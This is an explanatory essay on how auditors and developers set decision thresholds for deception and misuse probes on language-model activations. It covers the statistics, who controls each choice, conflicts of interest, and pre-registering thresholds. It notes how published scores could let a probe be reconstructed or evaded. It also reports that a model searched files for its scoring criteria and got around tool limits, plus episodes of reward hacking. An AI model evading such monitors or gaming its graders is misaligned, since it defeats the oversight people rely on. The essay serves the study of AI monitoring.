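# Setting decision thresholds for representation probes used in AI audits

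## What a probe threshold is and who handles it in an audit

A representation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score. For a deception probe, a higher score means the model's response is more likely to be dishonest. To turn scores into warnings, someone must choose a threshold, and the probe then flags any response that scores at or above it.

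Probes are appealing largely because they require little extra compute. A model already computes its activations whenever it processes text, so a probe adds only a small classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the work informed the probes Google runs in public versions of Gemini. Those probes look for misuse by the user. Probes for lies told by the model are at an earlier stage. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Thresholds work the same way for both kinds of probe, and much of the measured evidence on them comes from misuse probes.

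Thresholds matter to auditors, the outside parties who check a developer's claims about its model. The developer is the company that trains the model, and it usually runs the probe as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic examination that gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Suppose a company states that a deception probe flagged 24 of 10,000 responses. The auditor needs to know the threshold to tell whether 24 is many or few, and how the threshold was chosen to judge whether it is appropriate.

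### From activations to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, which the next layer takes as input. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe works on the activations of one layer. It multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

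score of token j = w · x_j + b

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The people who build the probe fit w and b to labelled examples, so that dishonest examples tend to come out high and honest ones low. The simplest way to score a whole response of n tokens is to average:

score of response = (1/n) Σ_j (w · x_j) + b

The simplest Gemini probe has this form. Kramár and colleagues then pass the result through a logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This keeps the scores in the same order, so any threshold on one scale has a counterpart on the other that flags the same texts. The constant b also matters little. Adding 1 to it raises every score by 1, along with any threshold derived from those scores, so no flag changes.

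Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, rebuilt a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced in 2025. The training examples were short factual statements, each under a standing instruction that called for either honesty or deception. The researchers cut the last five words off each statement and trained the probe on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. They chose the layer and the type of classifier by searching over the options on a separate validation set. To score a new message, the probe averaged over all the tokens of the model's answer, excluding its reasoning. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with answers. Because anyone can download the weights of the models they studied, the researchers were able to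 make all these decisions themselves, which auditors of commercial models can rarely do.

### False positives, recall and the quantile rule

The false-positive rate is the share of benign responses that the probe flags, where "benign" means honest for a deception probe and harmless for a misuse probe. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive or harmful responses that it flags. Each threshold gives one value for each rate, and this pair is called the operating point. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so reducing false alarms risks missing more deceptive or harmful responses.

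Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn deceptive response scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a study of probes for harmful prompts, Shire and Kim (2026) point out that if every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, but benign prompts can cross a fixed threshold.

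The usual way to choose the threshold starts from a false-positive budget, the share of benign responses that one is willing to flag. Somebody collects benign control data, which are responses taken to be honest or harmless, runs the probe on them and takes a quantile of the scores. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule down for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). With a budget α, it reads:

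T = the (1 − α) quantile of the benign control scores

With 1,000 benign responses and a budget of 1%, one sorts the scores and places the threshold at the tenth highest. With only 200 responses it sits at the second highest, and one odd response can shift it noticeably. (Some authors flag scores strictly above the threshold instead of at or above it. The difference matters only where scores tie.)

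The false-positive budget is a target, and the threshold is guaranteed to meet it only on the benign responses used to set that threshold. On any other set of benign responses, the realised false-positive rate is the number flagged divided by the number in the set. This rate can be several times the budget if those responses are of a different kind.

The quantile rule needs no examples of deception, so a developer can set a threshold without ever having caught its model in a lie. But the rule leaves recall unknown, because measuring recall requires cases with reliable labels. Shire and Kim assume that whoever runs the probe already has such cases for harmful prompts, but reliable labels are harder to get for lies. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so the evaluator has to establish what the model believes before measuring recall.

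Developers sometimes choose a threshold by weighting different errors instead of setting a false-positive budget. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate (1 minus recall) on validation data, with the most weight on false positives in everyday traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. The false-positive rate then depends on the weights, and developers need harmful examples to measure the miss rate. Kramár and colleagues drew the validation data from a different distribution than the test data to avoid tuning the threshold to the data on which they reported its errors.

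### A worked example

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and deceptive scores with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random benign score then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a budget α, the threshold is T = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) and recall is 1 − Φ(T − 2). The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive.

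| False-positive budget | Threshold | Recall | Benign responses flagged (of 9,900) | Deceptive responses flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 495 | 64 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 99 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 10 | 14 |

The probe and its AUROC are the same in all three rows. About one flag in nine is correct at the 5% budget and more than half are correct at the 0.1% budget, but at 0.1% the probe misses 86 of the 100 lies. The bottom row also gives 24 flags in 10,000, the number in the imaginary developer's statement. A model that never lied would produce the same number of flags if the realised false-positive rate were 0.24%.

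Choosing a false-positive budget implicitly sets how much false positives count relative to misses in the weighted-error rule. In the same example, if one percentage point of false positives counts as much as r points of missed deception, the threshold with the least weighted error is T = 1 + ½ ln r. With equal weights (r = 1), the threshold is 1, and the probe flags 16% of benign responses and catches 84% of deceptive ones. A budget of 1% corresponds to an r of about 14, and a budget of 0.1% to about 65.

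Real scores may not follow two normal distributions, and recall at a strict threshold can then be far lower than the AUROC suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect jailbreaks on Llama-2, an open-weight chat model, and tested it on twelve families of attack. Against one family, which appends an adversarial string to the request, the AUROC was 0.88, but at a 5% budget the probe flagged only 0.2% of attacks. Two normal distributions with equal spread and the same AUROC would have given recall of about one half. The two measurements are compatible because an AUROC of 0.88 means that an attack outscored 88% of benign prompts on average, whereas a 5% budget requires it to outscore about 95%. Attacks whose scores cluster between those two levels produce a high AUROC but are not flagged. The result shows that recall cannot be inferred from AUROC alone, but because it concerns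 jailbreaks, it does not show how often the scores of deceptive responses cluster this way.

### The choices behind a reported flag

A sentence such as "the probe flagged this response" depends on six choices. The developer normally makes most of them, though the method doesn't require this.

| Choice | What it settles | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The layer, the training examples and the weights w | The developer, or outside researchers where the model's weights are public |
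| Benign control data | Whose scores fix the false-positive rate | The developer; researchers tend to use public datasets |
| False-positive budget | How many false alarms are acceptable | The developer for a probe in use; in research, 1% or 5% by custom |
| Unit scored | Whether the threshold applies to a token or to a whole response | Whoever writes the scoring code, usually the developer |
| Threshold | The cut-off itself | Follows from the other choices under the quantile rule; otherwise the developer's judgement |
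| Cases shown | Which runs and transcripts reach the auditor | The developer, unless the auditor supplies the inputs |

Handling a threshold is more complicated when one company runs a probe on another company's model. Shire and Kim study a deployer who sets a threshold and freezes it, and then a new release that the deployer did not schedule replaces the model. One company therefore chooses the threshold, while a different company decides whether it still fits.

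Whether the threshold is set on token scores or response averages has already changed a headline result. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 deception probe, they could match its reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the described method and the released code. The code pooled the token scores from all the benign responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of that pool, but the probe classified each response by its average token score. When the researchers set the threshold on the benign responses' averages instead, recall on a dataset of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe had not changed, so the corrected threshold must have been higher. That is a little surprising, because averaging normally narrows the spread of scores and would lower the 99th percentile. One possible explanation is that some short benign responses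 had high averages, which had little effect on the percentile when long responses dominated the pool but more once each response counted equally.

The mismatch can also go in the other direction. A threshold might flag 1% of benign tokens but be applied so that a single token reaching it flags the whole response. If tokens were independent, this would flag 63% of benign 100-token responses (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 1%. A threshold is therefore meaningful only with the aggregation method it was set for. Some methods fall between the two extremes. One of the Gemini probes averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so that the rest of a long prompt does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

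Some systems have more than one threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe clears prompts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper one, and passes the rest to a larger language model for a decision. In one configuration, the larger model handled 8% of the prompts. Anyone who receives only the total number of flags from such a cascade cannot tell how many came from the probe, and so cannot work out the probe's operating point.

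The last choice is which cases to include, and it can undo the care taken over the others. An auditor may receive a sound threshold and correct scores, but only for the runs the developer selected. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting access to the same version of a model guards against this, because outsiders can repeat the runs and developers can't disclose only the favourable ones.

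### What the auditor can see

Writing on AI audits borrows its terms for access from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an outsider submits inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations, and white-box access opens the whole system, including its weights. These categories are somewhat coarse for thresholds, because an auditor could hold a complete file of probe scores and have no access to the model at all. Four levels of access fit the problem better: flags or counts only, scores on the developer's own runs, scores on inputs the auditor chooses, and the model's weights.

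An auditor who receives only flags or counts can compare the total with the stated budget and do little else. The 24 flags in the worked example are consistent with a model that lies 100 times in 10,000 responses and with one that never lies. The auditor also cannot tell what a lower threshold would have caught, because a response just under the threshold looks the same as one far below it.

Scores on the developer's runs remove that limit. The auditor can set the threshold anywhere and recount the responses that exceed it. If the developer includes the benign control scores, the auditor can also redo the quantile calculation and check the realised false positive rate. If labelled deceptive cases are included as well, the auditor can compute recall and the AUROC. Sharing these scores reveals little confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists evaluation results and artefacts separately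 from model internals and from weights in its inventory of things a company might share. The artefacts include test datasets, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs, and per-response scores would fit naturally among them. The auditor still has no scores for text that the developer did not choose to run.

If the auditor can submit inputs and receive scores back, the auditor can use its own benign control data. It could then measure the false-positive rate directly on material the developer has never seen, and use the results to set a new threshold for the same probe. One precedent involves misuse classifiers rather than deception probes. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute direct access to classifier scores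 while they tried to break its defences. The testers used the scores to refine their attacks, but the same technical arrangement would also let an auditor check a threshold. With a deception probe, somebody would still have to establish whether each response was honest, because the probe scores the model's own responses and a chosen prompt does not guarantee an honest or a dishonest one.

An auditor with the model's weights can extract activations at any layer, train a new probe and change the unit scored. To check the developer's probe, the auditor also needs its coefficients and scoring code, which do not come with the model. Without them, the auditor can build a separate detector but may still be unable to say whether the developer's flags were right. The developer may not need to hand over a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto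 white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any process on the system but not copy its parameters. For work on thresholds, that would be about as good as holding the weights.

Most auditors have much less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators used the same public interface as ordinary users, and that grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three readings of it: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. Only the grey-box and white-box levels include activations, so an evaluator with black-box access would see a probe's scores only if the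 developer volunteered them. Time is also scarce. The UK institute and the evaluation group Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. That is a short time in which to collect benign data, obtain scores and check a threshold.

Where such rules don't apply, access depends on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before launch, although the institute had worked with its classifier data during development. A review after launch can still find faults, but too late to change the safeguards the model is released with.

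## The case for letting the developer set the threshold

A serious argument for letting the developer set the threshold is that the developer sees the real traffic, pays for the review of every flag and has to run the detector every day. This section reconstructs that argument and the main objection to it. Several steps draw on what Google and Anthropic have published, but neither the argument nor the objection is any company's stated position.

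### What a flag costs at deployment scale

Suppose a deployed model gives ten million responses a day, 100 of them deceptive, and its deception probe behaves like the one in the worked example above. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe flags about 100,000 honest responses. At a recall of 37%, it also flags 37 of the 100 deceptive ones. Reviewers would read about 2,700 flagged responses for each deceptive one they found.

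If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day, reviewing one day's flags takes more than 1,000 people. Five minutes is an assumption, and a long transcript could easily take longer. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

| False-positive budget | Honest responses flagged per day | Lies flagged per day (of 100) | Reviewers needed | Cost of a missed lie, in false flags, that would justify the budget |
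|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 64 | 5,200 | 28,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 37 | 1,040 | 7,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 14 | 104 | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 430 |

The last column comes from writing down what errors cost in a day. Let N_b and N_d be the numbers of honest and deceptive responses, c_f the cost of a false flag and c_m the cost of a missed lie. Then:

daily cost = N_b · c_f · (false-positive rate) + N_d · c_m · (1 − recall)

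This is the weighted-error rule from the worked example, with r = (N_b / N_d) · (c_f / c_m). Here N_b / N_d is about 100,000 and r is about 14 at a 1% budget, so that budget minimises the cost only if a missed lie costs about 7,000 times as much as a false flag. At $5 per review, that is $35,000 per missed lie. In the earlier sample of 10,000 responses, where one in a hundred was deceptive, the same budget would minimise the cost if a missed lie cost seven times as much as a false flag. A budget that suits an audit sample can therefore be far too loose for deployment. The developer has the best information on two of the four quantities in the formula, N_b and c_f.

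Reviewers' wages are only part of c_f. Kramár and colleagues describe a system in which a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard instead of letting the model continue its answer. At the 1% budget, a deception probe used this way would interrupt 100,000 honest answers a day, and the developer would have to deal with the affected users.

The staffing figures are based on people reading every flag, but a language model can do the first reading far more cheaply. The Gemini cascade of probe and larger model cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt. Its weighted error was also slightly lower, although the error bars overlap. These results weaken the argument from staffing costs, at least for harmful prompts. A language model may help less with detecting lies, because the text of a well-told lie can look honest.

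### Real traffic and daily operation

Benign responses from real use matter most for setting a threshold, and the developer holds them. Google's researchers built their set of ordinary benign prompts partly from real chat and coding traffic, with personal information removed. They trained the probes on traffic from one Google product and drew the validation prompts from another. An outside auditor could not have assembled this material without Google's help.

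Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 measures how far test material can differ from real use. The scores reflect evaluation awareness (signs in the activations that the model represents its situation as a test), not deception. Anthropic compared its employees' real sessions in the programming tool Claude Code with simulated sessions from its audits. Only about 30% of the most realistic simulated sessions, which Anthropic derived from real ones, scored at or below the median real session, whereas half would have if the two scored alike. Audit transcripts that did not involve Claude Code scored substantially higher still.

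Anthropic gives no flagging threshold for this comparison, and deception scores may not shift in the same way. If a probe's scores do shift this way, a threshold calibrated on honest audit transcripts would be too high for real use and would miss more cases there than it should.

The threshold also needs adjusting while the probe is in use. A new product or a new group of users can change the scores of honest responses, and a threshold that worked last week may suddenly flag more responses than reviewers can check. The developer can fix this within hours, but an auditor whose access lasts only a few days won't be there to do it. If every change needed an outsider's approval, the probe would run at the wrong threshold until the approval came.

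### How developers have set thresholds

For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. They wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but could accept an occasional flag on a security question. They also cite the rarity of attacks, although they write that "true negatives" are very rare, and the reasoning only works if they mean attacks. The weight of 2 seems to have had no influence on the threshold, because they chose the threshold on validation data, and according to their list of datasets only ordinary prompts and short attacks had a validation portion. In effect, they set r at 10, the ratio of 50 to 5.

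An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which makes r 50. The researchers raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks, and they published results under both settings. These are the figures for the probe they selected for further experiments:

| Error on test data | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
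| Short harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The threshold may not account for the whole difference. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe and picked one using the same weighted error, so the two columns may describe different copies. Still, changing one weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the flags on ordinary prompts. On ten million ordinary prompts a day, that would be about 70,000 false flags instead of 21,000. Kramár and colleagues also tried a metric with a hard limit on the false-positive rate, which is closer to a budget, but found its sudden jumps confusing. These weights come from the research experiments, and Google may use others in its products.

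Anthropic uses a different practice to monitor a model during training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, describes a pipeline based on a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that splits a model's activations into many components, called features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Anthropic used contrasting pairs of examples to find features for deception, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) and other concepts. Like deception probes trained on labelled lies, these features need a cut-off.

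Anthropic periodically sampled training transcripts and computed the maximum activation of the features on each. It flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters in which a feature had activated on something uninteresting, such as a fictional character's scheming, and reviewed the most concerning of the rest by hand. Because a model does most of the sorting, each flag takes much less human time in this pipeline than it does for the reviewers in the table above.

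For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also published a rate that does not depend on a numerical cut-off. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated some activations into short English descriptions, and had a Claude-based classifier judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A second classifier judged that the model was exploiting the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, though Anthropic warns that this measure depends somewhat on the prompt. The developer writes the classifier's prompt, and its wording determines which episodes count, as a threshold would. Anthropic does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

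### Percentiles of audited transcripts and of benign data

A "99th-percentile threshold" can be computed from the audited transcripts or from benign control data. The first kind flags the top 1% of the audited transcripts, whatever the model has done. The second flags about 1% of the honest transcripts, plus any deceptive ones that score above it.

Take 100,000 audited transcripts, with scores distributed as in the worked example. If the model never lies, both rules flag about 1,000. Now suppose that 5,000 of the transcripts are deceptive. The benign threshold stays at 2.33 and flags 950 honest transcripts and 1,850 deceptive ones, or 2,800 in all. The excess over 1,000 is a warning in itself. An auditor who also knows the recall can estimate how much of the material is deceptive:

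share deceptive = (share flagged − α) / (recall − α) = (0.028 − 0.01) / (0.37 − 0.01) = 5%

The top-1% rule still flags 1,000 transcripts, but keeping to that number raises the threshold to about 2.95 and lowers recall from 37% to 17%. The rule therefore misses a larger share of the model's lies when the model lies more often. Reviewers would still notice the increase, because about 850 of the 1,000 transcripts they read would be deceptive, but someone who received only the number of flagged transcripts would learn nothing from it. A developer can still have good reasons to use this rule, because it fixes the review load in advance and gives reviewers the highest-scoring transcripts.

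Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview takes its percentile from a calibration set rather than from the transcripts under review, so it does not follow the top-1% rule. But in describing the method, Anthropic does not say what the calibration set contains. If the set is benign, the number of flags is informative in the way just described. If it consists of ordinary training transcripts, some of them may show the behaviour that the features are meant to find, and the number of flags would indicate only whether that behaviour was more common in the transcripts under review than in the calibration set. This matters little for Anthropic, which presents the flagged transcripts as individual case studies, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted a rate.

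Even when the threshold is set at a percentile of benign scores, the number of flags is informative only if lies are fairly common. In the deployment example, the 100 lies add 36 flags to a total of about 100,000. If responses are independent, that total varies by chance from day to day with a standard deviation of about 315. An actual false-positive rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would add 1,000 flags.

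### The conflict of interest

The developer benefits from fewer flags, because flags can delay a release or alarm customers. Raising the threshold removes some of them without any change to the model. In the deployment example, moving from a 1% budget to 0.1% cuts the reviewers from 1,040 to 104 and the lies caught from 37 to 14. A company might make that change to save money or to avoid learning about the lies, and an outsider who knows only the threshold cannot tell which. A developer could also conceal detections through other settings.

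This objection is strongest for the terms in the cost formula that the developer doesn't know or may misjudge. The developer knows how many responses its model gives and what it costs to review one, but not how many are deceptive, which is why it needs a probe. Much of the harm from a missed lie may also fall on users or the public, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set c_m too low and the threshold too high.

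The developer's best reply is to concede the incentive and offer to set the threshold in the open. It can fix the rule before seeing the scores, publish the budget or the weights, and record every later change. Kramár and colleagues come fairly close to this with their research probes. They changed a weight after seeing error rates, but they disclosed and explained the change and published the results under both settings. The change also produced more flags, the opposite of what the suspected incentive would favor.

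A developer can also argue that undetected deception hurts it too, because its own staff rely on the model. Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. Its pipeline flagged two episodes involving Mythos Preview. In one, the model searched a file system for the criteria used to score it, and in the other, it got around the limits of its tools to run shell commands. Anthropic published both and reports that it sometimes corrected training problems the pipeline revealed. So a developer that sets its own threshold may still report unflattering findings. But a few published cases cannot show how many similar ones scored just below the threshold.

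Publishing the rule for setting the threshold is a reasonable safeguard when the developer uses the threshold in daily operation, where delays and review costs are real. It is a weaker safeguard when the developer shows outsiders a count of flags as evidence that its model is honest, because the published rule does not give them the scores below the threshold.

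## The case for an auditor's threshold, or for publishing scores without one

When a developer offers a count of flags as evidence that its model is honest, the threshold is part of the claim being examined. If the developer also sets the threshold, it decides both what to claim and how strong contrary evidence must be to count. Anthropic's chief executive made a related admission about the company's model cards and risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

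Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue for outside review of general-purpose AI (GPAI) because organisational biases and commercial priorities constrain internal assessments. They point to European law, which requires outside assessment of high-risk medical devices. Their argument also applies to thresholds, even when the developer is honest. A company that has spent months keeping false alarms out of its product may, out of habit, set the same strict false-alarm limit for an audit, which then misses lies that its reviewers had time to find.

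### How many flags an audit can read

Suppose an auditor runs a probe on 2,000 benign transcripts. The probe flags 20 of them at a 1% false-positive rate and 100 at a 5% rate, and people could read all the flagged transcripts in either case. Suppose the auditor also runs it on 20 deceptive transcripts, with scores distributed as in the worked example, and that reviewing each flagged transcript takes half an hour.

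| False-positive budget | Benign transcripts flagged (of 2,000) | Deceptive transcripts flagged (of 20) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 20 | 7 | 14 hours |
| 5% | 100 | 13 | 56 hours |
| 10% | 200 | 15 | 108 hours |

Reading all 2,020 transcripts would take about 1,000 hours. Two people could read the flags at the 5% budget in three and a half days, which fits even into the few days that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% adds about 15 false flags for each extra lie caught. In the deployment example, where lies are a thousand times rarer, the same increase adds about 15,000 false flags for each extra lie caught.

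The deployment formula, which weighs missed lies against false flags, gives the same answer in another form. With 100 benign transcripts for each deceptive one, a 5% budget is the best choice if missing a lie is about 28 times as bad as raising a false flag. Reading 28 false flags takes 14 hours, which seems a modest amount of time to spend finding a lie that the developer missed.

A looser threshold catches more lies, but this advantage disappears if nobody reads the flagged transcripts. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold on 2,000 benign transcripts, applies it to 2,000 others and looks only at the number of flags. An honest model would produce 20 flags at a 1% false-positive budget, with a standard deviation of about 6, and 100 flags at 5%, with a standard deviation of about 14. For the count to rise two standard deviations above the expected count, about 35 of the transcripts would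 have to be deceptive at the 1% budget and about 47 at the 5% budget. The 5% budget requires more because its count varies more by chance. The looser threshold helps only if reviewers can tell which flagged transcripts contain lies, and for that they may need evidence beyond the text of the answer, such as tool logs.

### The auditor's data and incentives

One objection is that the auditor may lack realistic benign data, because the developer holds the real traffic. This matters less in an audit than in deployment. If the auditor is examining test transcripts, the controls should resemble them, and the auditor can often produce more controls with the same test setup, although it is harder to establish that these are honest. To estimate how often the probe would flag ordinary customers, the auditor still needs the developer's traffic, or at least scores from it.

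An auditor may also gain from finding problems. A report that a well-known model lies attracts attention and perhaps the next grant, and a lower threshold makes that finding easier to reach.

However, the pressures journalists have documented mostly favour leniency. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator paid by the company meets that requirement only if it could comfortably lose the contract.

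Needing access to developers can influence an auditor in the same way as money. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes an investigation of OpenAI by two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, after the company's agents had set off a hack of the AI firm Hugging Face. The investigators stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An auditor with that worry could set a probe's threshold too high for much the same reason as a developer.

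Both biases distort the result more when the auditor picks the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the model is honest, and at any single budget the auditor has a 5% chance of finding suspiciously many flags by luck. Trying four budgets on the same scores and reporting the worst raises the chance of a false finding to at most 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), and trying ten raises it to at most 40%. The true figures would be lower, because a transcript with a very high score is flagged at every budget. An outsider who sees only the chosen threshold cannot tell how many others the auditor tried.

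### Fixing the threshold before the cases are scored

The best reply to this objection is to borrow from clinical trials, where researchers register their analysis before they see the data. For a probe, the steps would be:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the probe, the unit scored and the false-positive budget, and the auditor fixes the list of cases to examine.
2. The developer scores the auditor's benign control data, and the auditor computes the threshold from those scores.
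3. The auditor deposits the threshold with someone whom neither side controls, or publishes a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the number but lets anyone check later that it has not changed. The auditor has to add a random string first, because otherwise anyone could hash likely thresholds until one matched.
4. The developer scores the audited cases, and the auditor reports how many reach the threshold.

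The list of cases comes first because a developer that knew the threshold could run the probe privately and offer only transcripts that score below it. Tlaie and Farrell recommend hashes and tamper-evident logs for showing that the model under test is the one the developer submitted. The same tools would also work for the list of cases and the threshold.

A threshold fixed early can still be a bad one. If the benign control data were unusually easy, the threshold could flag a tenth of the honest transcripts in the audit, and reviewers reading them would notice. The auditor should then be free to set a second threshold, as long as the report gives both results and explains the change. The agreement also has to cover the benign data, because an auditor who can swap that data later can move the threshold without breaking the rule.

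### Publishing scores or several operating points

Another way to keep one party from deciding the finding is to publish the scores, or recall at several false-positive rates, instead of relying on a single threshold. The main argument for this is that a flag discards most of the information in a score.

In the worked example, a transcript with score s is e^(2s − 2) times as likely to be deceptive as a prior of even odds would suggest, in the sense that deceptive transcripts produce that score e^(2s − 2) times as often as benign ones do. If one transcript in 100 is deceptive, this ratio gives the following probabilities:

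| Score | Flagged at a 1% budget (threshold 2.33)? | Ratio | Probability that the transcript is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | No | 13 | 12% |
| 2.35 | Yes | 15 | 13% |
| 3.50 | Yes | 148 | 60% |

The threshold separates the first two transcripts, which are almost equally suspicious, and groups the second with the third. A reader with the scores would avoid both mistakes. Computing the ratio requires labelled deceptive cases, but a reader with only benign scores can still calculate what share of honest transcripts score at least as high as the one in question.

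A more compact alternative is to publish recall at several false-positive rates. For example, a hypothetical second probe might give 45% of lies scores far above any honest response but be unable to distinguish the remaining lies from honest responses. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would have higher recall than the probe in the worked example, 46% against 37%. At 5%, it would have lower recall, 48% against 64%. Which probe looks better therefore depends on the false-positive rate chosen, and a reader who sees both results learns that the second probe can't distinguish more than half of the lies from honest responses.

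Outsiders have little guidance on which false-positive rate matters. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) asks developers which properties of a lie detector they care about most, and lists latency, accuracy and false-positive rate as candidates. Publishing results at several false-positive rates would spare the evaluator from guessing. But the strictest rate needs a large benign sample. With 2,000 benign transcripts, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on the two highest scores.

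The first drawback of publishing scores is that they can allow others to reconstruct the probe. A linear probe scores a response as w · x + b, where x is the average of the response's activations. If x has d numbers, the scores of d + 1 suitably varied responses are enough to solve for w and b. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, that is 4,097 scores. Anyone can compute x for a model with public weights once they know or guess the layer. Rounding the scores would prevent exact recovery but might still allow a good approximation.

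Outsiders cannot run a probe on a closed model themselves, because they lack the activations. They could still study which published texts score low, and live scoring would let them test new wordings. Tlaie and Farrell list systematic querying of an evaluation interface among the threats to remote audits, and note that it works best when the interface returns detailed answers without limits on use. Users trying to get past a misuse probe have an obvious reason to query it this way. With a deception probe, the greater concern is that later training might teach the model to produce activations that score low. FAR.AI's team think ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to teach a model to evade a probe than to evade a monitor that reads its output. They report an experiment that supports this, though their research programme is built on probes.

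A sensible compromise is to give the scores to the auditor and publish only recall at several false-positive rates, since a few percentages reveal almost nothing about w. Anthropic has a general policy of showing evaluators more than the public for a similar reason: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Tlaie and Farrell also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that exactly 1% of its benign scores reach the threshold. But such proofs may not scale to today's largest models, and they would not show that the benign data were any good.

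The second drawback of publishing scores without a threshold is that readers have no rule for deciding what the scores mean. A company could quote the result at a 0.1% false-positive rate and a critic could quote the one at 5%, each choosing the rate after seeing the numbers. An audit also has to reach a judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Nobody can falsify a claim that a probe would detect deception until someone states the required recall and the maximum false-positive rate.

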